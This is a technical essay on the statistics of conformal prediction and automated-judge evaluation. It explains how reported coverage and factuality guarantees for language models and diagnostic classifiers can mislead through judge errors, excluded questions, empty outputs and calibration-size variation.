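If a system just meets a 90% target, the judge accepts 900 of 1,000 outputs. Suppose experts find that 60 of the accepted outputs (6% of the total) are wrong and that 20 of the 100 rejected outputs are right. Then 900 − 60 + 20 = 860 outputs are correct, or 86%. Often nobody has checked the rejected outputs, so all of them could be wrong, and only 90% − 6% = 84% is assured.

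The 6% has to be a share of all outputs. In this example the judge accepts 60 of the 140 wrong outputs, or 43% of them. A paper could report either 6% or 43% as the judge's "false acceptance rate", but subtracting 43% from 90% would make no sense.

The judge's error rate also has to be measured on the same unit as the guarantee. In claim filtering, that unit is a whole response. If 2% of retained claims are false but accepted, and these errors are independent, a response with ten retained claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one. In prediction sets, each extra candidate gives the judge another chance to accept something wrong. If a judge accepts 3% of bad X-ray reports and its errors are independent, it has a 46% chance of accepting at least one report in a set of 20 bad ones. When that happens, the set counts as a success even though it contains no correct report.

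### Measuring the error on released outputs

Checking a random sample of raw claims, as Chen and colleagues did, measures the judge's error rate before filtering. Users see the claims that remain after filtering, and the judge's error rate on those can be quite different.

Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims and the judge wrongly accepts 40 false ones, or 4% of the total. The filter then keeps the 400 claims with the highest confidence. If the judge's mistakes were unrelated to confidence, about 16 of the 40 would pass the filter, which is still 4%. But the 40 claims might be popular misconceptions. A model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in most of its answers, so a confidence score based on repeated sampling will be high. If 36 of the 40 pass, then 9% of the released claims are false ones that the judge accepted.

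Calibration can't correct this, because the labels mark those claims as true. The opposite could also happen if the judge's mistakes are mostly on obscure claims that the filter removes. Someone has to check the system's final outputs to find out which effect occurs.

The number of outputs examined in such a check also matters. If experts examine 300 released outputs and find 18 that are accepted but wrong, the estimated rate is 6%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3.8% to 9.3%. A cautious author would subtract the upper end of that interval from the claimed 90% and say that about 81% is assured.

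### When a judge's errors are on the safe side

If a judge never accepts a wrong output, the subtracted term in the identity is zero, and the true rate of correct outputs is at least the guaranteed rate. Quach and colleagues prove that, in their method, a threshold calibrated with a stricter rule remains valid for the true standard, provided that every response the rule accepts is acceptable. Exact matching on trivia questions comes close to meeting this condition, so the trivia result is probably conservative. The CheXbert rule doesn't meet it, however many labels have to match, because it can accept a report that gives the wrong side or severity.

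A stricter definition of a correct report requires larger sets. Kontogeorgis and colleagues calibrated two methods with CheXbert on 196 examinations, then used radiologists' verdicts to measure coverage on the 97 others. Their rule was looser than that of Quach and colleagues, requiring only that agreement on positive findings reach a chosen level on a scale from 0 to 1. With a 70% target and a required agreement of 0.4, SCOPE-Gen, one of the two methods, returned about five of the ten reports, and 67% or 68% of its sets contained one that the radiologists accepted. At 0.5, the sets grew to between six and seven reports and coverage was 71%. At 0.6, neither method could produce a usable set at that target.

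With 97 examinations, a shortfall of two or three points could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't show that coverage failed. The result is also weak evidence that CheXbert is a good judge. The radiologists accepted 39% of all the generated reports, so a set of five would often contain an acceptable one even if the judge was poor. The method of Quach and colleagues exceeded the target, at 75% to 76%, but it did so by returning nearly all ten reports.

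Purely random labelling mistakes also tend to raise coverage rather than lower it. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) argues that calibrating with noisy labels is generally safe, except in some adversarial cases. A randomly wrong label is usually an answer to which the model gave a low probability, so the case gets a high nonconformity score, which raises the threshold and enlarges the prediction sets.

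An automated judge's mistakes are often not random, though. If it marks the model's confident errors as correct, those cases get low scores, and the threshold becomes too strict to include the true answers. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) allows for any pattern of mistakes and finds that coverage can be too high or too low. Some methods, such as the one in *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025), correct the threshold when the noise level is known. That correction assumes that, for a given true label, mistakes don't depend on the input. A judge that does well on typical presentations of a common disease but badly on rare ones would break this assumption.

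### What a small human-labelled sample can restore

Defenders of automated judges can reply that the problem is fairly easy to fix. The simplest remedy is to have people label the calibration set. The theorem doesn't require thousands of cases, and Mohri and Hashimoto used only 25 hand-labelled responses per cut-off. The guarantee then applies directly to human judgement and needs no correction.

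People can also label a small sample and use it to correct the judge's verdicts on a large one. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this with two rates, the share of right outputs that the judge accepts (its sensitivity) and the share of wrong outputs that it rejects (its specificity). The standard formula is

true rate = (accepted rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

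If a judge accepts 90% of outputs, and has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 60%, the true rate of correct outputs is 0.50/0.58, or 86%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relation in reverse to adjust the pass mark. Suppose a product may fail at most 10% of the time, and the judge flags 80% of real failures and 5% of good outputs. If the product failed exactly 10% of the time, the judge would flag 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of outputs, so 12.5% is the limit to test the flagged rate against.

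Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's errors without estimating the two rates separately. It takes the judge's average on the large sample and adds the human average minus the judge's average on the small one. If the judge accepts 92% of 5,000 outputs, and on 300 randomly chosen others it accepts 93% while experts accept 88%, the estimate is 92 + (88 − 93) = 87%. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the result is unbiased even when the judge is biased. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) uses the idea in the calibration step, for cases with few labels and plenty of unlabelled data.

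Correcting a language model's scores with human labels can prevent many false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through a comparison of four conditions that don't really differ. A researcher using the uncorrected scores would report a false difference every time. Correcting the scores with 30 human labels per condition reduced this to 3.7% of the time. Using the 30 human labels alone also gave 3.7%, so what the model's scores added was precision, as much as increasing the human labels from 30 to 47 per condition would.

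A judge doesn't have to be accurate to be useful in this way. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that on yes-or-no questions a judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because one can reverse its answers. This only works if labelled data have shown that the judge is usually wrong.

The reply holds where authors have collected human labels on outputs like those that users will see. An estimate corrected with these labels should come with a confidence interval, and it measures agreement with the people who did the labelling. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), which offers guarantees of this kind, warns against reading them as "absolute correctness certificates". Experts often disagree, so a claim about human judgement should state who judged and how they settled disagreements. *From Self-Confidence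 to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that a further correction is possible if the labellers' error rates are known, but it assumes that the labeller and the model judge make their mistakes independently. That assumption can fail because a labeller may well share a misconception that is common enough to be in the model's training data.

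## Checking which cases were left out

Even if every correctness label is right, a reported 90% can mislead when it applies to fewer cases than readers assume. Researchers sometimes drop questions that the model couldn't answer, or count blank outputs as successes. Some systems decline difficult cases, and their reported rate covers only the rest. There can be good reasons for these choices, but readers need to know which cases the 90% includes.

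### Questions with no correct candidate

ConU's guarantee assumes that at least one of the ten candidate answers to each test question is correct, and Wang and colleagues require the same of every calibration question. The 90% guarantee therefore applies only to questions that the model gets right at least once in ten attempts.

The rate for all questions is

P(set contains a correct answer) = P(a candidate is correct) × P(set contains a correct answer, given that a candidate is correct)

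If 70% of questions have a correct answer among the candidates, 90% coverage on those questions means 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% coverage of all questions. Out of 1,000 questions, 630 get a set with a correct answer, 70 have a correct candidate that the threshold excludes, and 300 have no correct candidate. A user can't tell in advance which kind of question they are asking, so they face a failure rate of 37% instead of 10%.

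In an appendix, Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption is safe. They reason that all N calibration questions have a correct candidate, so by exchangeability the chance that a new question lacks one is at most 1/(N+1), or less than 0.4% with 270 calibration questions. But the researchers kept only calibration questions that had a correct candidate, so an unscreened new question is not exchangeable with them. By the same argument, even a very poor model would almost always find the right answer, as long as the questions it failed were screened out of the calibration set.

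The share of questions with no correct candidate can't be calculated from ConU's accuracy figures. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answered 37.88% of the MedQA questions correctly, but that figure is for its single most likely answer, whereas the ten candidates are random samples. If a model has a 20% chance of giving the right answer on each independent attempt, ten attempts will include it 89% of the time. The share of MedQA questions with no correct candidate could therefore be far below the 62% that the model answered incorrectly.

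The coverage figures are a better clue, because coverage over all questions can't exceed the share of questions that have a correct answer among the candidates. With a 99% target, ConU's coverage was above 99% for every model and dataset. For Vicuna-13B on MedQA, it was 99.94%, although the model's most likely answer was right only 44.42% of the time. Either ten attempts almost always produced a correct answer, or the test set left out the questions where they didn't. The paper's assumption makes the second explanation more likely.

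### Keeping unanswerable questions in the calibration set

Several of the same researchers later addressed this problem. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, keep every calibration question, including those without a correct candidate, and work out the lowest error level that the system can reach:

α_l = N·L/(N+1)

Here N is the number of calibration questions and L is the share of them without a correct candidate. The formula comes from supposing that the system returns all its candidates for every question. Even then, it misses the N·L calibration questions that have no correct candidate. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, the system's expected miss rate on it is the average over all N+1 questions, which is at least N·L/(N+1).

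With 100 calibration questions, 30 of them unanswerable, α_l is 30/101, or 29.7%. The rank argument gives a slightly stricter limit. Only 70 of the questions have a finite nonconformity score, so a finite threshold can guarantee coverage of at most 70/101, which means an error level of at least 30.7%. At any lower error level, the system would have to return every possible text to keep its guarantee. The two limits differ by 1/(N+1), which hardly matters with thousands of questions.

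For Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on MedMCQA, α_l was 0.3342 with half the data used for calibration and 0.3294 with 70%, so the highest target available was about 67%. On clinical questions from another benchmark, MMLU, it was about 71% for one Vicuna model and 74% for a larger one. ConU reported at least 90% coverage on MedMCQA for all seven of its models. The 23-point gap between that and Qwen's 67% suggests that screening can have a large effect, but it doesn't measure the effect, because the models were different.

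The limit of 67% comes from counting the questions that ConU's assumption excludes, so it doesn't mean that SConU is worse than ConU. The limit applies only when the candidates come from sampling. If a question has four fixed options and the model gives a probability for each, the system can always return all four.

Another remedy is to sample more answers. In SConU, Wang and colleagues record how many attempts each calibration question needs before a correct answer appears. They sort these counts and use the one at the usual conformal position as the number of attempts for new questions. They tested this with four models on TriviaQA and MedMCQA. When they allowed at most 10% of questions to have no correct candidate, the actual share averaged between 8.2% and 9.1%. If a threshold then keeps a correct candidate for 90% of the questions that have one, overall coverage is at least 0.9 × 0.9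 = 81%. Extra attempts cost money, and they don't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

### Empty texts that count as correct

In claim filtering, an empty text passes because it contains no false claims. Suppose 950 of 1,000 filtered outputs pass, which is 95%, and 400 of those are empty. Of the 600 outputs with some text, 550 pass, or 91.7%. All 50 failures are among these 600, since an empty output can't fail. In general,

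share of non-empty outputs that pass = 1 − (1 − overall pass rate)/(share of outputs that are non-empty)

Empty outputs count as free of false claims. If a system only just meets a 90% target and 40% of its outputs are empty, 83.3% of the non-empty outputs are free of false claims. A system that left nine in ten outputs empty would meet the target even if all the others contained false claims.

Some real systems come close to this. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested models that search Wikipedia up to three times before answering. They used 60 questions from each of three datasets and filtered out claims that matched the retrieved passages poorly. With GPT-4o-mini and a 95% target, 96.43% of outputs passed on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But only 9.70% of outputs had any text left, and according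 to the paper, 71.72% of those were fully supported.

The results for GPT-4o-mini at three target levels show how differently the same filter can behave on two datasets:

| Dataset | Target | Non-empty outputs | Fully supported, among non-empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 71.7% |
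| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 95.1% |

On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% barely changed the reliability of the answers users would see. The overall pass rate went up because more outputs were empty. On TriviaQA, the answers that remained after filtering were much more reliable, but more than half the questions got no answer at the strictest level.

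The 71.7% may even be too high. If 96.43% of outputs passed and 90.30% were empty, then 6.13% passed with some text left, which is 63% of the 9.70% that were non-empty. The two figures probably differ because Rehman and Yeh average the rate over 100 random splits of the data, so a split with one non-empty output counts as much as a split with eight.

The experiments used only 30 test questions per split, so about three answers survived on Natural Questions at the 95% target. GPT-4o-mini also labelled its own claims. The small calibration set helps explain why the filter removed so much. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, the threshold is the score at position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, rounded up to 30. This is the highest score that any unsupported claim received in the calibration set, so a single unsupported claim with a high score can cause the filter to remove most of the text.

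A stronger model did better in a later study, Rehman and Yeh's *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), which let GPT-6 Luna decide when to search again. Without filtering, 65.33% of its answers on Natural Questions were fully supported. At a 95% target, this rose to 89.14% among the non-empty answers, so the filter did select better answers, but it left text in only 17.23% of outputs.

An empty output can be the right response, since a medical chatbot that gives no answer and refers the patient to a doctor may do less harm than one that guesses. But a reader who sees "95% factual" will probably imagine 95 useful answers out of 100, so a paper needs to report the share of non-empty outputs beside the pass rate.

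### Measuring whether the remaining text is useful

Chen and colleagues propose four measures to report alongside the usual pass rate:

- The non-empty rate is the share of outputs that keep at least one claim.
- Non-vacuous empirical factuality is the pass rate among non-empty outputs, such as the 91.7% in the example above.
- Sufficient correctness is the share of outputs with enough correct information to answer the question.
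- Conditional sufficient correctness is the number of filtered outputs that are sufficient, divided by the number of original outputs that were.

The last two measures are needed because a text can be non-empty and true but still useless. For example, if someone asks how often they need a shingles vaccine and the filter leaves only "it is best to consult a healthcare provider", the output passes the first two measures without answering the question.

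Suppose that 80 of 100 original answers are sufficient and 40 remain so after filtering. Sufficient correctness is 40/100, or 40%, and conditional sufficient correctness is 40/80, or 50%. Filtering made 40 answers insufficient, and the other 20 were already insufficient. Chen and colleagues report that the conditional figure consistently matched or exceeded the unconditional one, but this is true by definition, because the two share a numerator and the conditional figure's denominator can't be larger. The size of the gap is more informative. It was wider for mathematics problems and search queries than for biographies, which means that more of the shortfall on those two datasets came from the original answers.

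In the experiments, the model always received reference material that was meant to be sufficient to answer the question, so an empty output was a failure rather than sensible caution. At high target levels, the filter kept few of the true claims with every scoring method tested. In one test, the researchers replaced a quarter of the claims in both the calibration and test data with plausible falsehoods. The filter still reached its target, but the non-empty rate dropped sharply, which the pass rate alone would not have shown.

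Better scores can reduce this loss without weakening the guarantee. When Chen and colleagues gave the scoring model the reference text, the filter kept more true claims and left fewer outputs empty. Small models trained to check whether one text supports another often matched much larger language models. However, a language model judged whether each output was sufficient, so these usefulness figures also depend on an automated judge.

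### Lowering the stated level to keep more text

Cherian and colleagues also began by improving the scores, combining four confidence scores with weights chosen to preserve as many claims as possible. On the medical questions, this raised the average share of claims kept at a 90% target from 24% to 39%, so the filter still removed most claims on average.

Their second method therefore adjusts the target level for each prompt. It predicts how far the level must fall for the filter to keep at least 70% of the claims, then calibrates the filter for that level. In the shingles example, the stated level drops from 90% to 63%, and the filter keeps nearly the whole answer. The user gets a readable text with a warning that it has a fair chance of containing a false claim.

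The stated levels have to be calibrated, as a weather forecaster is if it rains on 70% of the days with a 70% forecast. The theorem guarantees this for groups of prompts with similar levels. For instance, among outputs with a stated level between 70% and 75%, between 70% and 75% should contain no false claim. The same can hold within chosen topics or data sources. In tests on medical questions, the stated levels closely matched the observed rates.

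The stated levels in the medical experiment ran from 50% to 85%, so a hospital that required 90% could not have had that level for the texts it wanted to keep. A 63% level means that about 37% of such outputs contain at least one claim that the judge would reject. The 63% is an average over prompts with similar levels, even though it looks like the probability for a single answer when printed beside it.

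The method also needs more data, because the cases used to learn the levels can't be reused for calibration. Cherian and colleagues used 1,421 prompts to learn the scores and levels, and 2,354 others for calibration in each test. Their theory assumes that prompts are independent draws from one distribution. The 70% target isn't guaranteed, so some outputs lose more of their text. If the scores are only weakly related to the truth, the stated level may fall so low that it is almost useless to the user.

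For biographies, where the scores were less reliable, Cherian and colleagues also relaxed the definition of success. An output passed if it contained no more than three false claims, and they aimed to keep 80% of the text. They suggest that this standard might suit a request for ten holiday ideas. It would be a poor standard for drug doses, and a reader who compared only the percentages could easily miss the change.

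### Claims about the cases a system answers

Many systems decline difficult cases, which usually go to a person. A hospital might then want to know how often the system is right when it does answer. The original guarantee gives a limited answer. If at most 10% of all cases are errors, and the system answers 60% of cases, then the error rate among answered cases is at most 10/60, or 16.7%. In general,

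error rate among answered cases ≤ α/(share of cases answered)

The actual error rate may be much lower than the bound, because a good system declines the cases it would have got wrong, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. If the system answers only 10% of cases, the bound is 100%, which any system would meet.

A yes-or-no diagnosis can reach this bound. Suppose the system acts when the prediction set contains one label and refers the patient to a doctor when it contains both. As in the infliximab experiment, a set with both labels always includes the correct one, so every error falls on a patient who isn't referred. If coverage is 90% and the system refers 40% of patients, one in six of the remaining patients gets a wrong label or an empty set.

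Leaving out empty prediction sets raises the reported coverage, the opposite of what happens when empty texts are left out, because an empty set doesn't contain the correct answer and so counts as a miss. If 900 of 1,000 sets contain a correct answer and 50 are empty, coverage is 90% overall and 94.7% among non-empty sets. In ConU, Wang and colleagues report coverage for non-empty sets, which is close to 100% on MedQA. This figure is legitimate if the paper also gives the number of empty sets.

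SConU declines questions on which the model seems unusually uncertain. For each new question, it counts the calibration questions on which the model was at least as uncertain, adds one, and divides by N+1, where N is the total number of calibration questions. If there are two such questions out of 99, the result is 3/100. SConU declines the new question when this value is low.

For a new question that is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the chance of a value of 5% or less is at most 5%. A system with that cut-off therefore answers at least 95% of such questions, and a 10% error level becomes at most 10/95, or 10.5%, among those it answers. Wang and colleagues make the stronger claim that the answered questions keep the original guarantee. In their tests on health questions with Qwen-2-7B, declining to answer outliers reduced the average error from 10.19% to 9.38%. The plain theorem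 doesn't guarantee this improvement, because the system screened the test questions but not the calibration questions.

Not every declined question is a breach of exchangeability, because even a random sample from a single pool will contain some very uncertain questions. A question from an unfamiliar source can also pass the check if the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

To get a 90% guarantee for answered cases, researchers can fix the rule for declining in advance and apply it to the calibration cases too. If the rule would accept 600 of 1,000 labelled cases, they set the threshold at the score in position 541 of those 600. A new case that passes the rule is then exchangeable with those 600, and the theorem applies directly. The rule's decision on each case must depend only on that case, and researchers must not adjust the rule after seeing how well the system did on the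 calibration cases.

This doesn't work for empty texts, since the threshold determines which outputs are empty. The simplest remedy is to freeze the finished system and check a fresh random sample of its non-empty outputs. If 190 out of 200 are correct, the estimate is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%. The claim should also include the share of questions answered, because this can vary widely at the same target. Rehman and Yeh found that, at a 95% target, GPT-6 Luna gave a non-empty answer to 51% of the questions from TriviaQA but only 17% of those from Natural Questions.

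## Reading coverage averaged over random splits

Readers also need to know how a reported coverage rate was measured. Researchers usually shuffle one labelled dataset, calibrate on one part and measure coverage on the other. They repeat this, often 100 times, and report the average. Mohri and Hashimoto, Rehman and Yeh, and the SConU team all tested their methods this way. The average usually lands close to the target. Because shuffling makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable, this would happen with almost any model and any data, so it is little evidence that the guarantee holds in practice.

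### Why the average matches the target

Suppose a dataset has four cases, with nonconformity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and the target coverage is 75%. Each split uses three cases for calibration and one for testing. The threshold's position among the sorted calibration scores is (3 + 1) × 0.75 = 3, so the threshold is the largest of the three. The prediction set contains the correct answer in three of the four possible splits, and misses it when the test case is the one with the score of 0.9. Average coverage is exactly 75%, and it would be the same if the 0.9 were 0.4 or 400, because only the order of the scores matters.

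The same holds for any dataset without tied scores. By the rank argument behind the original theorem, the average over all possible splits with n calibration cases is

average coverage = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1)

With 250 calibration cases and a 90% target, the expected coverage averaged over random splits is 226/251, or 90.04%. The theorem assumes that patients or users are exchangeable, but here the researcher makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable by splitting the data at random.

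We can therefore learn very little about the data from this result. If someone replaced every correct answer in a medical dataset with a wrong one, average coverage would still be 90%, although the sets would be larger. Average coverage would also be 90%, with small sets, if a language model had memorised the whole benchmark during training, because shuffling would put memorised questions in both parts. On new questions, the same threshold could exclude many correct answers. In the kidney-disease study *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), coverage was only 22% to 25% on a second dataset, against a 90% target, and no number of random splits of the first dataset could have revealed that.

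The experiment tests whether the code implements the method correctly. Angelopoulos and Bates list it among their "correctness checks" and write that if average coverage differs from the theoretical value by more than chance allows, there is probably a problem with the implementation.

Their code sample shows why the check is useful. In the December 2022 version, a misplaced bracket makes the program round 0.9009 up to 1 when there are 1,000 calibration cases and the target is 90%. The threshold is then the largest calibration score instead of roughly the 901st smallest. Average coverage would be 1000/1001, or 99.9%, so the check would reveal the error.

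### The coverage of one calibrated system

A hospital that installs a diagnostic model will usually calibrate it once and then use the same threshold for every patient. The model's long-run coverage is the share of future cases whose correct answer scores at or below that threshold. If the threshold happens to fall at the 86th percentile of the population's scores, coverage stays at 86% until someone recalibrates.

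The distribution of this calibration-conditional coverage is known exactly when cases are independent draws from one distribution and scores don't tie. On a percentile scale, the n calibration scores are n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest of them, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so coverage follows what statisticians call a Beta distribution:

calibration-conditional coverage ~ Beta(k, n+1−k)

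The Beta distribution of coverage has mean k/(n+1), the same as the average over splits, and variance k(n+1−k)/((n+1)²(n+2)), or roughly α(1−α)/(n+2). Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if scores can tie, coverage tends to be higher than a Beta distribution with mean 1 − α would give. The usual guarantee concerns only the mean. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail determines how often a hospital gets a bad calibration.

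For a 90% target, the formula gives these values:

| Calibration cases | Mean coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 19.7% |
| 50 | 90.2% | 4.1 points | 11.2% |
| 200 | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.01% |

Kladny and colleagues demonstrated this with their images of colon tissue. They trained a model on 10,000 images and divided the rest into two parts. They drew many separate calibration sets of 10, 50 or 200 images from the first part and used the second to measure each set's coverage. Mean coverage exceeded 90%, as the theorem predicts. But 19% of the ten-image sets gave coverage below 85%, while almost none of the 200-image sets did.

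The 19% can be predicted from the number of calibration cases. With ten cases, the position is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9, which rounds up to 10, so the threshold is the largest of the ten scores. Coverage is below 85% only if all ten scores fall within the lowest 85% of the population's scores, which has probability 0.85^10, or about 0.197. Ten calibration cases from any source, not just colon tissue, would carry the same risk.

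If 100 hospitals each calibrate the same model on ten images, all drawn from the same population, mean coverage across the hospitals will be about 91%, but about 20 of them will have coverage below 85%. Seeing more patients won't raise coverage at those 20, because each hospital applies the same threshold to all its patients. About 65 of the hospitals will have coverage above 90%, but that doesn't help patients at the others.

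Kladny and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the usual guarantee has "no implications" for a single calibration. If miscoverage averages at most 10% across calibrations, at most one calibration in five can have miscoverage of 50% or higher. That limit is weak, though, and they are right that a small calibration set is risky in practice, even though the theorem holds for any calibration size.

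The number of calibration cases needed depends on how close coverage must be to the target. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, calculated how many are needed for a 90% chance of landing close to a 90% target. Getting within five percentage points takes 90 cases, which many hospitals could collect. Getting within one point takes 2,429 cases, and within half a point 9,733. Some methods guarantee a minimum coverage with a stated confidence over calibration sets, but they also need a lot of data for the guarantee to be useful.

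Studies of language models often use few calibration cases. With the 25 responses that Mohri and Hashimoto used for each cut-off and an 80% target, a system's long-run coverage has a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so there is about a 9% chance that it is below 70%. Coverage averaged over many splits doesn't show this variation. With 250 calibration cases, 250 test cases and a 90% target, the average over 100 splits has a standard error of only 0.3 points, which more splits would reduce further. The long-run coverage of any one system still has a standard deviation of 1.9 points, however many splits are run.

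The variation also allows selective reporting. Papamichalis, Ruane and Papamichalis (2026), in *Replicable Conformal Prediction*, note that two hospitals calibrating one model on their own data will get different thresholds, even if their patients come from the same population. In a test with the language model Llama-3.2-1B, two independent calibrations produced different prediction sets for 45% of the contexts. Someone who calibrates repeatedly can choose the threshold that gives the smallest sets, which also has the lowest coverage. With 200 calibration cases and 20 attempts, the chosen system's coverage would average about 86% instead of 90%.

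A researcher who runs 100 random splits and releases the system with the smallest sets may not realise that this choice invalidates the guarantee, even though each calibration had a valid one beforehand. Papamichalis and colleagues propose rounding thresholds up to a shared grid, so that repeated calibrations usually give the same system. This makes the sets slightly larger and requires more calibration data. A simpler safeguard is to choose the calibration set before looking at any results.

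### Ordinary variation mistaken for bad data

Measured coverage varies more than long-run coverage because the test set is finite too. Given a fixed threshold, the number of correct sets among m test cases follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The bias itself varies from one calibration to the next according to the Beta distribution. The combination is called a beta-binomial distribution, which *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also derives for a finite test set. Its variance is

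variance of measured coverage = k(n+1−k)(n+m+1)/(m(n+1)²(n+2))

The variance of measured coverage on one random split is roughly α(1−α)(1/n + 1/m), where n is the number of calibration cases and m is the number of test cases, so both contribute in the same way. The variance of the average over R random splits is R times smaller.

Marques F. shows that the distribution of coverage depends only on the target level and the sizes of the calibration and test sets. This result also holds for random splits of a fixed dataset, because shuffling makes every ordering of the scores equally likely. If no scores tie, unusual cases in the dataset change neither the average coverage nor its spread.

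SConU mistakes normal variation between splits for a sign of anomalous data. Wang and colleagues plotted the average miscoverage of eight language models over 100 random splits, with a shaded band extending one standard deviation on either side. Each plot used about 500 health or economics questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, half of them for calibration. Where the band rose above the target error rate, they took it to show "significant data point anomalies". But even in a correct experiment, nearly half the splits have more errors than the target, and a band centred near the target will always extend above it.

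With 250 calibration and 250 test questions and α = 0.1, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.0267, or 2.7 percentage points. The paper lists the standard deviations for two of the models, so one can compare them with the theory:

| Target error | Theory | Qwen-2-7B, health | Qwen-2-7B, economics | LLaMA-3.1-8B, health | LLaMA-3.1-8B, economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.027 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.027 | 0.036 |
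| 20% | 0.036 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| 30% | 0.041 | 0.042 | 0.037 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

Most of the values are about what ordinary sampling would produce. A standard deviation estimated from 100 splits is uncertain by about 7%, so 0.029 is consistent with the theoretical value of 0.027.

The exception is the 0.036 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on economics at the 10% level, which is about five standard errors too high. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, and so are unusual questions, which can't widen the spread across random splits when scores are untied. Tied scores, a much smaller usable dataset or a mistake in the code could each explain it. The figure deserves investigation, though the same model's values at the 20% and 30% levels look normal.

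The paper also marks average error rates above the target as violations. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, the average was 10.19% against a target of 10%. The theoretical average is 25/251, or 9.96%, with a standard error of 0.27 points over 100 splits, so the result is less than one standard error above it. The other averages above target in the same comparison are also within two standard errors of their theoretical values.

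Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that finite samples cause minor fluctuations. Their filter for unusual questions reduced the spread in most comparisons at the 10% level, but that doesn't make the original spread abnormal. In their experiments that calibrate on one subject and test on another, however, nobody shuffled the subjects together, so large errors there are evidence that exchangeability has failed.

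### A single test on white blood cells

Some studies test a system on one split instead of averaging over several. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) combined three neural networks to sort images of single blood cells into nine types. Their main dataset had 16,027 images from 78 patients. They calibrated on 1,282 images and tested on 3,205, keeping all of a patient's images in the same part. Coverage was slightly below all three targets.

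| Target | Measured coverage | Standard error from the test images | Standard error including calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.2% | 0.4 points | 0.7 points |
| 90% | 89.7% | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 80% | 79.7% | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |

The last two columns treat the images as independent. Counting only the variation from the test images, 94.2% is about two standard errors below 95%. This particular system may well have a real shortfall, since a fixed threshold can have long-run coverage below 95% without contradicting the theorem. When the variation from calibration is included, the result is only about one standard error low, and the other two are closer still. All three results are below target, but they come from the same calibration and test images, so they aren't independent evidence of a shortfall.

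The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the test images came from only 16 patients and the calibration images from about six. Images from one patient share a blood smear, a staining procedure and perhaps a disease. If the correlation between two images from the same patient were just 0.05, then with about 200 images per patient, the 3,205 test images would carry as much information as roughly 290 independent ones, and the 1,282 calibration images as much as roughly 110. The standard error at the 90% target would rise from 1.0 to about 3.4 points. Mehmood and colleagues warn, when discussing a different measure in the paper, that clustered images can make results look more precise than they are.

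Clustering by patient also affects the guarantee. Two images from one calibration patient are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles an image from a new patient, so the images aren't exchangeable and the plain theorem doesn't apply image by image. Mehmood and colleagues write that their calibration set satisfies exchangeability because they never used it to train or select the model, but that separation is necessary, not sufficient. Splitting by patient was still the right choice, since a laboratory will use the system on new patients. Shuffling the images would have restored the theorem, but only for new images of patients already in the calibration set.

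The paper is more careful in its abstract and results than in its discussion. The abstract reports the "slight shortfalls" and says that the authors don't claim to have met the targets. The results section correctly adds that coverage below the target doesn't prove the method invalid. But the discussion credits conformal prediction with "guaranteed reliability" and says that this strengthens the case for deployment in clinical workflows. Neither the theorem nor a test on 16 patients can support those claims.

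In a second test, the authors recalibrated on 1,000 images from another dataset and tested on 1,000 more. The results column headed "Target met?" has "Yes" for the 90% target, where coverage was 90.2%, and "No" for the 95% target, where it was 94.6%. The standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.0 points even if the images are independent, so chance could easily have reversed both answers. Reporting an interval would be more useful.

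The study's coverage figures also imply that many prediction sets were empty. The model's single best guess was right about 99% of the time on the main test set, and no prediction set there contained more than one label. If coverage was 89.7%, then in at least 9% of cases the best guess was correct but the set was empty. At the 80% target, at least 19% of the sets must have been empty. The authors nevertheless say that the sets were "overwhelmingly" of size one at all confidence levels. For a model this accurate, a target of 80% or 90% makes the system withhold many correct answers.

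### What split averages are good for

Random splits can reveal bugs with little computation, because a program can store each case's score and then reshuffle the scores thousands of times without running the model again, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend. With 250 calibration and 250 test cases, average coverage over 10,000 splits has a standard error of about 0.03 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a bug that makes the program take the 225th score instead of the 226th, which lowers average coverage from 90.04% to 89.64%.

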